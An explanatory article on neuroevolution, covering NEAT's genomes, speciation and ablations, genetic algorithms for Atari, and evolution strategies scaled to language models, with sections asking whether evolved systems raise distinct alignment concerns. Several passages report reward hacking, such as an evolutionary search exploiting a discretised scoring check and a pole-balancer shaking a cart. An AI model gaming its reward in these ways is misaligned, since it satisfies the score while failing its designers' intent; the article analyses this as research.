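# Neuroevolution and evolution strategies in deep learning, and what they mean for AI alignment

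## Training networks by selection and training them by gradients

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks by repeated mutation and selection. A program makes many slightly different networks, scores each on a task, and builds the next round from those that scored well. Most AI systems in use today, including the large language models behind chatbots, are instead trained with gradients, which means a program computes a derivative that gives the direction in which to change each of the network's parameters. Either procedure can produce a capable network whose inner workings nobody designed. The field of AI alignment tries to make such systems do what their designers intend, so the choice of procedure matters to it if selection and gradients tend to produce different kinds of unintended behaviour.

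### Two ways to set the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. It can be written as y = F(x, W), where x is the input, W is all the weights, and y is the output. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) gives the example of a network that plays the video game Pong. Its input is the pixels of the screen, and its output is the probabilities of moving the paddle up, down or not at all. Such a network might have about 1,000,000 weights, and training it means finding values for them that win games.

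Gradient training uses a measure of error that varies smoothly with the weights. If the input is a picture of a handwritten 7, the error is large when the network assigns a low probability to 7. Backpropagation works backwards from the output through the layers and computes how much a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the error. These derivatives make up the gradient. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples. A single backward pass gives a direction for every weight, which is a large part of why the method works for networks with billions of weights.

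Reinforcement learning is used for the many tasks where nobody can supply the right answer at each moment. An agent acts in an environment, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The standard methods let the network choose its actions partly at random, record which actions came before a reward, and use backpropagation to make those actions more probable. This is still gradient training, but the gradient is a noisy estimate from sampled actions, and it gets worse when the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it.

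Selection needs only a fitness function, which gives each candidate a score (called the reward in reinforcement learning), and no derivatives. Suppose a program starts with 100 networks with random weights. It tests each one on the task, keeps the best 20, and replaces the other 80 with offspring of the survivors. Mutation makes an offspring by adding small random changes to a parent's weights, while recombination, or crossover, combines weights from two parents. The program then scores the new population and repeats the process until some network is good enough, without ever working out why a network scored well.

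Selection can search over things that have no derivative, such as the wiring of a network, but it is less efficient than gradient training wherever an exact gradient is available. In preliminary tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, OpenAI found an evolutionary method as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), reports that a small network classified the same digits with 98.9% accuracy when trained with backpropagation, 96.2% with OpenAI's evolutionary method and 82.4% with a simple genetic algorithm. These figures come from single runs, so only the large gaps mean much. The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, because gradient methods also have to estimate their direction by sampling.

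Selection and gradient training both raise whatever score the designer wrote down, which may not capture what the designer wanted. Scoring well without achieving the designer's goal is called reward hacking. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, where they used an evolutionary system to search for mathematical objects. Some problems required a quantity to be positive everywhere, but the scoring program checked a discrete version of that condition, and the search exploited the difference. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on the same kind of system, therefore makes manually designing an "unhackable evaluator" the first step.

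### Four procedures called "evolution"

Researchers use the word for at least four procedures, which differ in what varies and in what the score does.

The form of evolution strategy now common in deep learning keeps one set of weights. At each step it makes perhaps 100 copies, adds random noise to each, scores them, moves the original weights toward the noise that scored better, and discards the copies. OpenAI says the method has "very little to do with biological evolution" and describes it as a way of estimating a gradient from random guesses.

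Picturing evolution strategies as the survival of winning copies can be misleading, as recent work on language models shows. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of about seven billion weights on Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles, with 30 noisy copies per step. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the original fell to about zero, but the original kept improving. The noise in a copy that does less badly than the others still points in a better direction, and averaging over all 30 cancels much of the random movement. Following only the best copy's noise, scaled down to a normal step, improved the model less than the full average did.

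A genetic algorithm is closer to the ordinary meaning of evolution. It keeps a population of separate networks and makes mutated copies of the successful ones. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues used one to train networks of over four million weights to play Atari video games. Their version omits recombination and draws parents at random from the top scorers, so a network just inside the cut-off is as likely to be drawn as the best one. They class evolution strategies as gradient-based and their own algorithm as gradient-free. NEAT, a genetic algorithm from 2002, mutates the networks' wiring as well as their weights.

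A program can also generate tasks together with the agents that solve them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, trains a network for each course, and tests walkers from one course on another. POET is an example of open-ended search, which is designed to keep producing new and more complex results with no fixed final goal. It adjusts the walkers' weights with an evolution strategy, and adds a way to generate tasks without people writing each one.

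In the remaining procedure, selection acts on computer programs and a language model writes the mutations. AlphaEvolve, the system that Georgiev and colleagues applied to 67 mathematical problems, prompts a language model to alter some of the better programs found so far. A scoring program runs each new version, and the next round builds on those that score well. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) also lets the language model write and run its own analyses before it submits a program for scoring, while several such searches run in parallel and exchange their best candidates. These systems evolve code rather than network weights, and the model that writes the mutations was trained by gradients. When such a search exploits a flawed score, it is therefore evidence about selection under a flawed score, but it has little bearing on whether evolved weights behave differently from weights set by backpropagation.

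### From the 1980s to 2026

Ingo Rechenberg's original evolution strategy of 1965 compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better, according to Dailey and colleagues. John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the 1970s, according to Risi and colleagues in *The Basics*. Researchers began to evolve neural networks in the late 1980s, the decade in which gradient descent became popular for training them. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) traces the later history through Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures that competed with one another, to NEAT in 2002. Fast graphics processors made backpropagation the predominant method during the 2010s, and *A Study of Hybrid and Evolutionary Metaheuristics* (2025) describes a considerable decline in evolutionary training as a result. Interest revived in 2017, when *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative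 to Reinforcement Learning* by Salimans and colleagues, the paper behind OpenAI's post, matched standard methods on several benchmarks, and Such and colleagues followed with their genetic algorithm. POET appeared in 2019, as did Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms, systems that would learn to produce general AI by themselves. The networks in this work had at most a few million weights. In September 2025, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied an evolution strategy to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion of them. It used a population of 30, where earlier work had used 10,000 or more. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits this result with breaking a long-held assumption about the population size required. Several variants for language models followed in 2026, along with program searches such as AgenticEvolve.

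### What would count as a distinct concern

Evolutionary search raises a distinct alignment concern if it can produce unintended behaviour that is absent, or clearly weaker, under gradient training. Reward hacking in general does not qualify, since reinforcement learning with gradients is also prone to it. Qiu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning hacks its reward more readily than an evolution strategy does, which would count in evolution's favour. The concern would be distinct if evolved networks exploited the same flawed score more often than gradient-trained ones, provided that the comparison used the same task and network and both methods had optimised about equally hard. If one method had optimised harder, it could look more dangerous merely because it reached higher scores.

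A difference inside the network, such as evolved weights perhaps tolerating random changes better, is also a concern only if it leads to unintended behaviour. The answer may differ among the four procedures. An evolution strategy that closely tracks the gradient leaves little room for a difference, while a genetic algorithm leaves more. With POET, a worry about tasks that nobody wrote might remain even if the training method changed, because Wang and colleagues note that other reinforcement learning algorithms could in principle replace its evolution strategy. That worry would concern open-ended search, however the agents' weights were trained.

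The several kinds of evidence on these questions do not carry equal weight. A mathematical result holds wherever its assumptions do, so how well it applies to a real network depends on how closely the network meets them. Dailey and colleagues analyse an evolution strategy on a reward that changes linearly with the weights. They show that the expected movement along the gradient is the same for any population size, while the random sideways movement shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the population size. Because real rewards are curved, they extend the model to curved rewards and check it against actual training runs.

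Controlled comparisons are the most direct test of the words "clearly weaker", because they change the training method and keep everything else as similar as possible. They are hard to do well. For example, Such and colleagues gave their genetic algorithm a billion frames of Atari play and compared it with published results for DQN, a gradient-based method, from 200 million frames. They call their game-by-game comparisons preliminary. Narrow experiments are a different problem. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes a result by Abdi and colleagues on forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. The result came from a small training set, one model, one training task and one held-out benchmark, so it is hard to tell a broad loss of ability from overfitting to the training examples.

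A demonstration shows that something is possible, but not necessarily how typical the result is or whether gradients would have led to it too. Such and colleagues, for example, showed that a simple genetic algorithm could train Atari networks with four million weights, which many researchers had doubted. Case reports are weaker evidence. They record what researchers happened to notice during other work, such as the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues found. They usually include no count of the times nothing went wrong and no gradient-trained system for comparison, so they are good evidence that a failure occurs but poor evidence of how often.

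Qiu and colleagues report a lower rate of reward hacking with an evolution strategy. They explain that the method optimises the average score over many nearby weight settings, which they think is harder to hack than the score of a single setting. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the size of the noise used to generate those settings should affect how much hacking occurs. An experiment could test this by varying the noise while keeping the same flawed reward.

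## How NEAT and genetic algorithms evolve networks

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) was for years the most widely used genetic algorithm in neuroevolution. It evolved both the weights and the wiring of small networks. In 2017, Such and colleagues instead evolved millions of weights in networks with fixed wiring.

### Evolving the wiring

In the 1990s most researchers who evolved networks chose the wiring by hand and let evolution find the weights. They usually placed one layer of hidden nodes between the inputs and the outputs and connected every hidden node to every input and output. It was unclear whether evolving the wiring too was worth the effort. Cellular Encoding, a method that did evolve the wiring, solved the hardest version of a standard balancing task in 1996. Enforced Subpopulations (ESP) then solved the same task five times faster with fixed wiring, by restarting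 with a new random number of hidden nodes whenever it got stuck. Kenneth Stanley, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, still thought that wiring mattered. In the textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, Stanley's supervisor, Risto Miikkulainen, recalls telling him that the idea would probably not work.

Stanley and Miikkulainen published NEAT in 2002, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, to solve three problems. The first was how to sensibly cross two networks that have different wiring. The second was how to keep a new node or connection in the population long enough for the weights around it to adjust, since new structure usually lowers the score at first. The third was how to keep networks small without a penalty for size, because nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be.

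NEAT describes each network by a genome, which is mainly a list of connections. Each connection gene records its start and end nodes, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number that identifies the gene for the rest of the run. Every network in the first generation has only inputs and outputs, with random weights on the connections between them.

Most mutations change weights. In the original experiments, a genome had an 80% chance of weight mutation in each generation. When this happened, each weight had a 90% chance of a small change and a 10% chance of a completely new value. Two rarer mutations enlarge the network. One joins two unconnected nodes with a connection of random weight. The other splits a connection by switching it off and putting a new node in its place, with one connection leading in and one leading out. The connection leading in gets a weight of 1 and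 the one leading out gets the old weight, so the network at first behaves almost as it did. Populations of 150 networks used a 3% chance of adding a node and a 5% chance of adding a connection.

### Crossing two networks by hand

Crossover is difficult even between networks with identical wiring. The order in which a genome lists its hidden nodes doesn't affect what the network computes, so a network with three hidden nodes can be written in six ways. Suppose one parent lists its nodes as A, B, C and the other lists the same nodes as C, B, A. An offspring that takes the first two positions from the first parent and the last from the second gets A, B, A and loses C. Researchers call this the competing conventions problem.

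NEAT solves this problem by numbering connection genes. The program keeps one counter for the whole run and gives the next number to each connection gene that a mutation creates. Offspring inherit these innovation numbers, also called historical markings, unchanged. Two genes with the same number therefore come from the same mutation and connect the same nodes, even if their weights now differ. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number.

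For example, suppose a population of networks has inputs A, B and C and one output, Z. The initial genes are 1 (A→Z), 2 (B→Z) and 3 (C→Z). An early mutation splits B→Z with a hidden node H, which switches gene 2 off and creates genes 4 (B→H) and 5 (H→Z). Two lines of descent then separate. A mutation adds gene 6 (A→H) to the first line, and a later one adds gene 7 (C→H) to the second. The table shows a cross between one network from each line, assuming parent 2 scored higher.

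| Gene | Connection | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Type | A possible offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→Z | 0.7 | 0.3 | matching | 0.7 |
| 2 | B→Z | −0.5 (off) | −0.5 (off) | matching | −0.5 (off) |
| 3 | C→Z | 0.5 | 0.9 | matching | 0.9 |
| 4 | B→H | 0.2 | 1.0 | matching | 1.0 |
| 5 | H→Z | 0.4 | −0.5 | matching | 0.4 |
| 6 | A→H | 0.6 | none | disjoint | none |
| 7 | C→H | none | −0.8 | excess | −0.8 |

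Genes 1 to 5 are matching genes because both parents have them, and the offspring takes each one from a randomly chosen parent. Gene 6 is disjoint because parent 2 lacks it but has a gene with a higher number. Gene 7 is excess because its number is higher than any in parent 1. Disjoint and excess genes come only from the fitter parent, here parent 2, so the offspring gets gene 7 but not gene 6. If the parents had been equally fit, the offspring would have inherited genes 6 and 7 each at random.

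Under this rule, when one parent is fitter than the other, the offspring inherits exactly the fitter parent's connections, and crossover mixes only the weights. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* suggests that crossover could produce a network with the skills of two parents that are good at different subtasks. But the original NEAT could combine the wiring of two such parents only if their fitness was equal.

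### Species and shared fitness

A network with a new node often scores worse than its rivals for several generations, and would soon die out if it had to compete with all of them. NEAT therefore divides the population into species, so that networks compete mainly with others like themselves. It measures how different two genomes are by their compatibility distance:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

Here E is the number of excess genes, D is the number of disjoint genes, and W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes, including disabled ones. N is the number of genes in the larger genome. Dividing by N keeps long genomes from counting as different just because they are long. Stanley and Miikkulainen allow N to be set to 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts, and in most of the experiments they were 1, 1 and 0.4.

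The parents in the table have one excess gene and one disjoint gene. The weights of their matching genes differ by 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.5. With N set to 1, the distance is 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2. This is below the usual threshold of 3.0, so the parents are compatible. To sort a new generation into species, NEAT compares each network with one randomly chosen member of each species from the previous generation. The network joins the first species whose representative is within the threshold, or starts a new species if there is none.

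Fitness sharing then keeps a large species from taking over. NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of these shared values. That sum equals the species' average fitness, so a species gets no extra offspring for being large. Suppose an established species has 140 networks with an average fitness of 20, and a new one has 10 networks with an average of 10. In the next generation of 150, the old species gets 100 networks and the new one gets 50. The new species grows even though its average fitness is half as high, which gives its networks' weights time to improve. However, a species can no longer reproduce if its best fitness has not risen for 15 generations.

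### Balancing two poles

The main test of NEAT was balancing two poles hinged to a cart, one a metre long and the other 10 centimetres. The network pushed the cart along a 4.8-metre track and had to keep both poles within 36 degrees of vertical for 100,000 time steps, about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, the network received the positions and velocities of the cart and the poles. Stanley and Miikkulainen reported that NEAT evaluated 3,600 networks on average before it found a solution, compared with 3,800 for ESP and 80,000 for a conventional genetic algorithm with fixed wiring. The difference from ESP was not statistically significant, but NEAT's solutions were smaller, with at most four hidden nodes compared with ESP's ten.

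The harder version withheld the velocities, so a network had to infer them from how the positions changed. If fitness had depended only on balancing time, a network could have scored well without estimating velocity, by shaking the cart quickly back and forth to keep the poles up. To prevent this, earlier work on Cellular Encoding had introduced a different fitness function, which NEAT also used. It gave a weight of 0.1 to balancing time and 0.9 to keeping the cart and the long pole near rest. A solution also had to work from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions.

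NEAT solved this version after 33,184 evaluations on average, compared with 169,466 for ESP and 840,000 for Cellular Encoding. ESP had to restart about four times per solution, and NEAT never did. Excluding restarts, the two methods progressed at similar rates, so the advantage of evolving the wiring was that NEAT got stuck less often.

Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time, which researchers call ablation, and ran each version on the easier task.

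| Version | Average evaluations | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting networks | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting networks and no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, ten hidden nodes from the start | 30,239 | 80% |

"Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies" concluded that every component of NEAT was necessary, but the evidence is stronger for some components than for others. The averages leave out runs that found no solution within 1,000 generations. Without growth, 16 of the 20 runs failed, so the average of 30,239 evaluations comes from only four runs and understates how much removing growth hurt performance. Growth was clearly important to NEAT, but the task didn't require it, since ESP used ten fixed hidden nodes and solved the task about as quickly as full NEAT.

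The evidence for speciation is weaker than it looks, because the version of NEAT without species also had to start from random networks. No new structure would have survived otherwise. That version was seven times slower than full NEAT, but random starts alone account for almost all of the slowdown. Removing species as well raised the average number of evaluations by only about a tenth, though it raised failures from one run in 20 to five in 20. Crossover reduced the number of evaluations by about a third, but NEAT solved the task every time without it.

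### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

Such and colleagues dropped species, growth and crossover. They used the network design of DQN, which had learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Each generation had 1,000 networks. The program drew parents from the top 20 and made each offspring by adding a small random number to each weight. Because luck affects game scores, it also tested each of the top ten on 30 more games to find the best one, then copied that network unchanged into the next generation.

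Storing a thousand networks of this size takes a great deal of memory, and sending them between machines is slow. The program avoided both by storing how each network came about. A computer's random numbers are not truly random, and the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. Such and colleagues write a mutation as

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σε(τₙ)

where θₙ is the full set of weights after n mutations, τₙ is the seed of the latest mutation, ε(τₙ) is the noise which that seed produces, and σ is the size of the mutation, 0.002 in the Atari experiments. Given the seed for the original random weights and the seed of every mutation since, the program can repeat the steps and rebuild the network exactly. The list grows with the number of generations and not with the number of weights. For the final Atari networks it took up a few thousand bytes, between 8,000 and 50,000 times less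 than the weights themselves. The method works only for networks that evolved in this way, since others have no such list of mutations.

Such and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm's scores on 13 games with published scores for DQN, A3C (another gradient-based reinforcement learning method) and OpenAI's evolution strategy. They also ran a random search, which generated networks with random weights and kept the best one, with no mutation or inheritance. The table shows the three games on which the genetic algorithm had the highest score and three on which it was far behind.

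| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

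A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and each of the other trained methods had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. The comparison is rough because the methods had unequal amounts of play, A3C's scores came from a different set of starting positions, and Such and colleagues had chosen the genetic algorithm's settings by trying 36 combinations on six of the same 13 games.

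Random search did surprisingly well, beating DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving ice floes to build an igloo, and then enter it. One random network did this repeatedly and scored 3,620. Its median over 200 new starts was 3,170, so its score did not depend on a lucky sequence of moves. The genetic algorithm still outscored random search on every game, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection did contribute. But on Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. Good solutions to some of these games must lie close to random starting weights, so success on them is weak evidence that a genetic algorithm can handle hard problems.

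The genetic algorithm did worse on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. It took about 1,500 generations to reach the usual standard for success, compared with about 100 for the evolution strategy. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues could not explain the gap.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in a maze, and its reward depended on its straight-line distance from the goal. Heading straight for the goal led into a dead end, where the genetic algorithm got stuck. The algorithm found the goal when it used novelty search, which ignores the reward and selects robots for ending up in places where others had not. In eight of ten runs, the evolution strategy rarely got past a narrow corridor before the dead end. Such and colleagues think this is because an evolution strategy improves the average score of its noisy copies, many of which hit the walls, while a genetic algorithm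 needs only one network that gets through. If they are right, the two methods can favour different behaviour even with the same task and reward.

### Why large networks are not trained this way

NEAT has one gene for every connection. In *Neuroevolution*, Stanley (2017) considers this workable for several hundred connections but not for very large networks. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and adding that many by mutation, at one per second, would take about three million years.

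NEAT's main advantage also became less relevant. It searched quickly because it kept the number of weights low, but deep learning succeeded by using many weights. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* attributes the performance of deep networks to overparameterization, meaning they have far more weights than the task requires, each of which does very little. Backpropagation can adjust all of those weights at once, whereas NEAT's single score for each network does not show which weight to change.

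Graphics processors widened the gap because they are fast when they apply the same operation to many arrays of the same shape, but a NEAT population contains networks of many shapes. *TensorNEAT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) padded the networks with empty entries until they all had the same shape, and ran robot-control tasks up to 500 times faster than a standard NEAT program. This speedup came more than two decades after NEAT and solves only the hardware problem, since larger networks still need a gene for each connection.

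Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci developed HyperNEAT to get around that limit. The experimenter first places the nodes of a large network at fixed positions in space. NEAT then evolves a second, small network that takes the coordinates of any two nodes and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so a few genes can describe a regular pattern of millions of connections. This suited walking robots, whose gaits are also regular.

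A later version, ES-HyperNEAT, also evolves where the nodes go. (Here "ES" stands for "evolvable substrate", not "evolution strategies".) It places more nodes where the small network's output varies most, so each candidate has a different set of nodes. *On Scaling Coordinate-Based Neuroevolution* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) found that this prevents a graphics processor from building a whole population at once. Padding does not help, because the program must still work out each candidate's nodes separately. The paper cites earlier work in which dividing the images among separately evolved networks raised ES-HyperNEAT's accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits from 21% to 43%. Both figures are far below what backpropagation achieves with a small network.

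### Evolved structure in 2025 and 2026

People have used NEAT for many small problems. Stanley mentions video games, the art website Picbreeder, and an estimate of the mass of the top quark at the Tevatron particle accelerator. For larger networks, researchers have mostly used evolution to choose the wiring and gradient training to set the weights. CoDeepNEAT, a descendant of NEAT, does this by evolving the components of a deep network together with the plan for assembling them. By 2017 Google was using hundreds of graphics processors for similar searches.

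Recent projects use language models to guide the search. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) does this for neural architectures and also draws on the genealogy of earlier candidates. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) does it for spiking networks, whose nodes communicate by brief pulses as neurons do. When gradient training still sets the weights, as in CoDeepNEAT, unintended behaviour in the finished network is hard to attribute to evolution alone. Selection may have favoured a design that learns to exploit the score, but gradient training produced the weights that exploit it.

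Small evolved networks are also useful on devices with little memory, and on chips that support only low-precision weights or simple on-off nodes, which gradient training handles poorly. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* adds that such networks can be easier to understand, because each addition has a purpose that its evolutionary history can in principle reveal. For example, one of NEAT's solutions to the harder pole-balancing task has a single hidden node that detects whether the poles are falling towards or away from each other, so the network doesn't have to compute their separate velocities.

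However, not every addition NEAT makes has a purpose, even on a simple task. Stanley and Miikkulainen also ran NEAT 100 times on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network needs only one hidden node to compute it. NEAT solved the task every time, but only 22 of the 100 solutions were that small, and the average solution had 2.35 hidden nodes.

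## How evolution strategies train a network

Salimans and colleagues gave the evolution strategy its modern form at OpenAI in 2017. Their program uses noisy copies of a network to estimate the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. Later versions for language models use the same basic calculation.

### Averaging the score over noise

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ. In reinforcement learning, F often has no useful slope. A tiny change in the weights may alter none of the network's actions, which leaves the score exactly as it was, or it may alter a single action that loses the game. Salimans and colleagues therefore improve the average score of the networks around θ:

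J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise scale σ sets how far the copies lie from θ, and E is the average over all possible values of ε.

Averaging the score over noisy copies of a network creates a slope where the score itself is flat. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its score is 1 if w is above 0 and 0 otherwise. At w = −0.1 the score is flat, so we can't tell from it which way to move w. But if we add noise with σ = 0.1, 16% of the copies have weights above 0, and at w = −0.05, 31% do. The average score therefore rises steadily as w approaches 0.

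The gradient of J follows from one observation. The copies x = θ + σε have a normal distribution centred on θ, and J is the integral of F(x) times the density of that distribution. If θ changes, the score of any particular x stays the same and only the density moves. Differentiating J therefore means differentiating the density, which is always smooth. For a normal distribution, the derivative is the density multiplied by (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. This gives

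∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The formula contains F but no derivative of F, so a program can estimate it by trial. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw n lists of noise, ε₁ to εₙ.
2. Add σεᵢ to the weights, run the resulting network for a whole episode, such as one game, and record its total score Fᵢ.
3. Multiply each list of noise by its score, add up the results, and divide by nσ.
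4. Move the original weights by this estimate times a learning rate α, and discard the copies.

The new weights are θ + α(1/nσ)ΣFᵢεᵢ. As σ shrinks, J approaches F, so on a smooth score the method comes close to ordinary gradient training.

### One step by hand

Take the score −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. The weight is now 0, σ is 0.1, and the two draws of noise are +1 and −1. The first copy has a weight of 0.1 and scores −(0.1 − 3)² = −8.41. The second has a weight of −0.1 and scores −9.61. The estimate is

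(1 / (2 × 0.1)) × (−8.41 × 1 + −9.61 × −1) = 1.2 / 0.2 = 6

The true gradient, −2(w − 3), is also 6 at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves to 0.6 and the next step starts from there.

The first copy alone would have given an estimate of −84.1, which points the wrong way, and the second alone would have given 96.1, which is far too large. Their average is 6, the correct value, because the copies use opposite noise and the large part of the score they share cancels out. Salimans and colleagues always test noise in such pairs, ε and −ε, a method known as mirrored sampling. Even a mirrored pair is right only on average. On this score, a pair gives an estimate of 6ε², which is 1.5 if ε is 0.5 and 24 if ε is 2. Because the average of ε² is 1, the average estimate over many pairs approaches 6.

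Salimans and colleagues also replace the scores with their ranks before computing the update. If four copies score 10, 11, 12 and 5,000, the last one counts the same as if it had scored 13. This rank shaping keeps one lucky copy from dominating the update, and they found that it made the method less likely to get stuck early in training. They kept σ fixed because adjusting it during training brought no benefit.

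The noise also has to change what the network does. On some Atari games, noisy copies of a standard network tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, so their scores carried little information. Salimans and colleagues solved this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of example inputs and makes an untrained network more sensitive to small changes in the image. Montezuma's Revenge remained difficult. The player must reach a key on the first level, and according to their post, random actions occasionally get there, but a network with random weights very rarely does.

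### Workers that exchange single numbers

When a gradient-based method runs on many machines, the machines have to send each other whole gradients, with one number for every weight. Evolution strategies avoid this by generating the noise from random seeds. Every worker knows all the other workers' seeds, so after testing its own copy of the network, it sends out only its score. For a network with a million weights, that is one number instead of a million. Each worker then rebuilds everyone's noise from the seeds, combines it with the scores, and arrives at the same new weights. Such and colleagues later used random seeds to store their networks compactly.

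The main result of 2017 was the speed this made possible. The evolution strategy took about 11 hours to teach a simulated humanoid to walk on one 18-core machine, and 10 minutes with 1,440 cores on 80 machines. A3C typically took about 10 hours on 32 cores, and Salimans and colleagues found it hard to speed up by adding machines because of the communication this required.

The method saved time but used more data. On Atari, it needed between 3 and 10 times as much play as A3C to reach similar scores. Each network played for a billion frames, compared with 320 million for A3C. The total computation was about the same because the evolution strategy did no backpropagation. It did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28, often by a wide margin. It scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 551.6. In robot control, it matched the final score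 of TRPO, another gradient-based method, with less than a third of TRPO's data on a swimming task, but needed about eight times as much data as TRPO on a walking task.

The simulated humanoids also learned unusual gaits, such as walking sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never observed with TRPO. This was an early sign that the two kinds of training can lead to different behaviour on the same task with the same reward, but Salimans and colleagues did not report how often these gaits appeared, and they attributed the difference to how the methods explore. If the score only rewards progress along the track, a humanoid that walks backwards has not exploited a flaw in it.

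### Long episodes

Salimans and colleagues argued that evolution strategies have an advantage when episodes are long. In standard reinforcement learning, a network that plays a game of 1,000 moves makes 1,000 random choices and then receives a total score, which gives little information about any one choice. The estimated gradient is a sum with one random term for each move, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game. An evolution strategy adds random noise to the weights once and uses the whole game to test it, so the variance of its gradient estimate does not grow with the number of moves.

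The argument assumes that the two methods explore to a similar degree and that single actions correlate little with the final score. Reinforcement learning can also reduce the problem by giving less weight to later rewards or by training a second network to predict future reward, but both can bias the gradient if actions have lasting effects.

An experiment with Pong supports the argument. Salimans and colleagues varied how often the network chose an action, from every frame to every fourth frame, so the number of decisions in a game varied by a factor of four. The network learned at about the same rate each time, in around 100 updates. The same reasoning made the method attractive for language models, which may write a long answer and receive one reward at the end.

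### The problem of dimension

One objection to evolution strategies is that a network has too many weights for random guesses to find a good direction. A random direction has a fair chance of pointing roughly uphill when there are two weights, but with a million it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient. According to theory for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps required grows in proportion to the number of weights.

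Salimans and colleagues replied that the difficulty depends on the problem and need not depend on the number of weights. In their example, a model predicts y from an input x. Feeding it x twice, with a separate weight for each copy, doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. The evolution strategy makes the same progress once the noise and learning rate are scaled down to match. On Atari, they got slightly better results from a larger network than from a smaller one. These networks were still thousands of times smaller than today's language models, so the experiments could not show what would happen at that size.

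### Fitting the noise into memory

The size of language models was at first a practical problem for evolution strategies. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and each noisy copy needs a noise value for every weight. Qiu and colleagues avoided storing either the noise or the noisy copies. Their program generates the noise for one layer from a seed and adds it directly to that layer's weights, then does the same for the next layer. After the model answers the test questions, the program regenerates the same noise from the seed and subtracts it. Beyond the model itself, each process needs only enough extra memory for one layer. The program also applies the final update layer by layer and seed by seed.

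Qiu and colleagues left out much of the 2017 method, including mirrored sampling, rank shaping and virtual batch normalization. Instead of ranks, they used z-scores, calculated by subtracting the average score of the 30 noisy copies from each copy's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Each copy always chose the most probable next word, so any difference in score came from the weights, not from random word choice.

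### EGGROLL

A graphics processor is fast only if it does a lot of arithmetic with each number it reads from memory. An Nvidia H100 needs to do about 300 operations per byte, or it spends most of its time waiting for data. Language models normally reach this level by applying one matrix of weights to hundreds of inputs at once. If every input goes to a different noisy copy of the model, the processor must read a separate matrix for each input and does less than one operation per byte, no matter how large the population is. Qiu and colleagues tested each copy on hundreds of questions, which keeps the processor busy but limits the number of copies.

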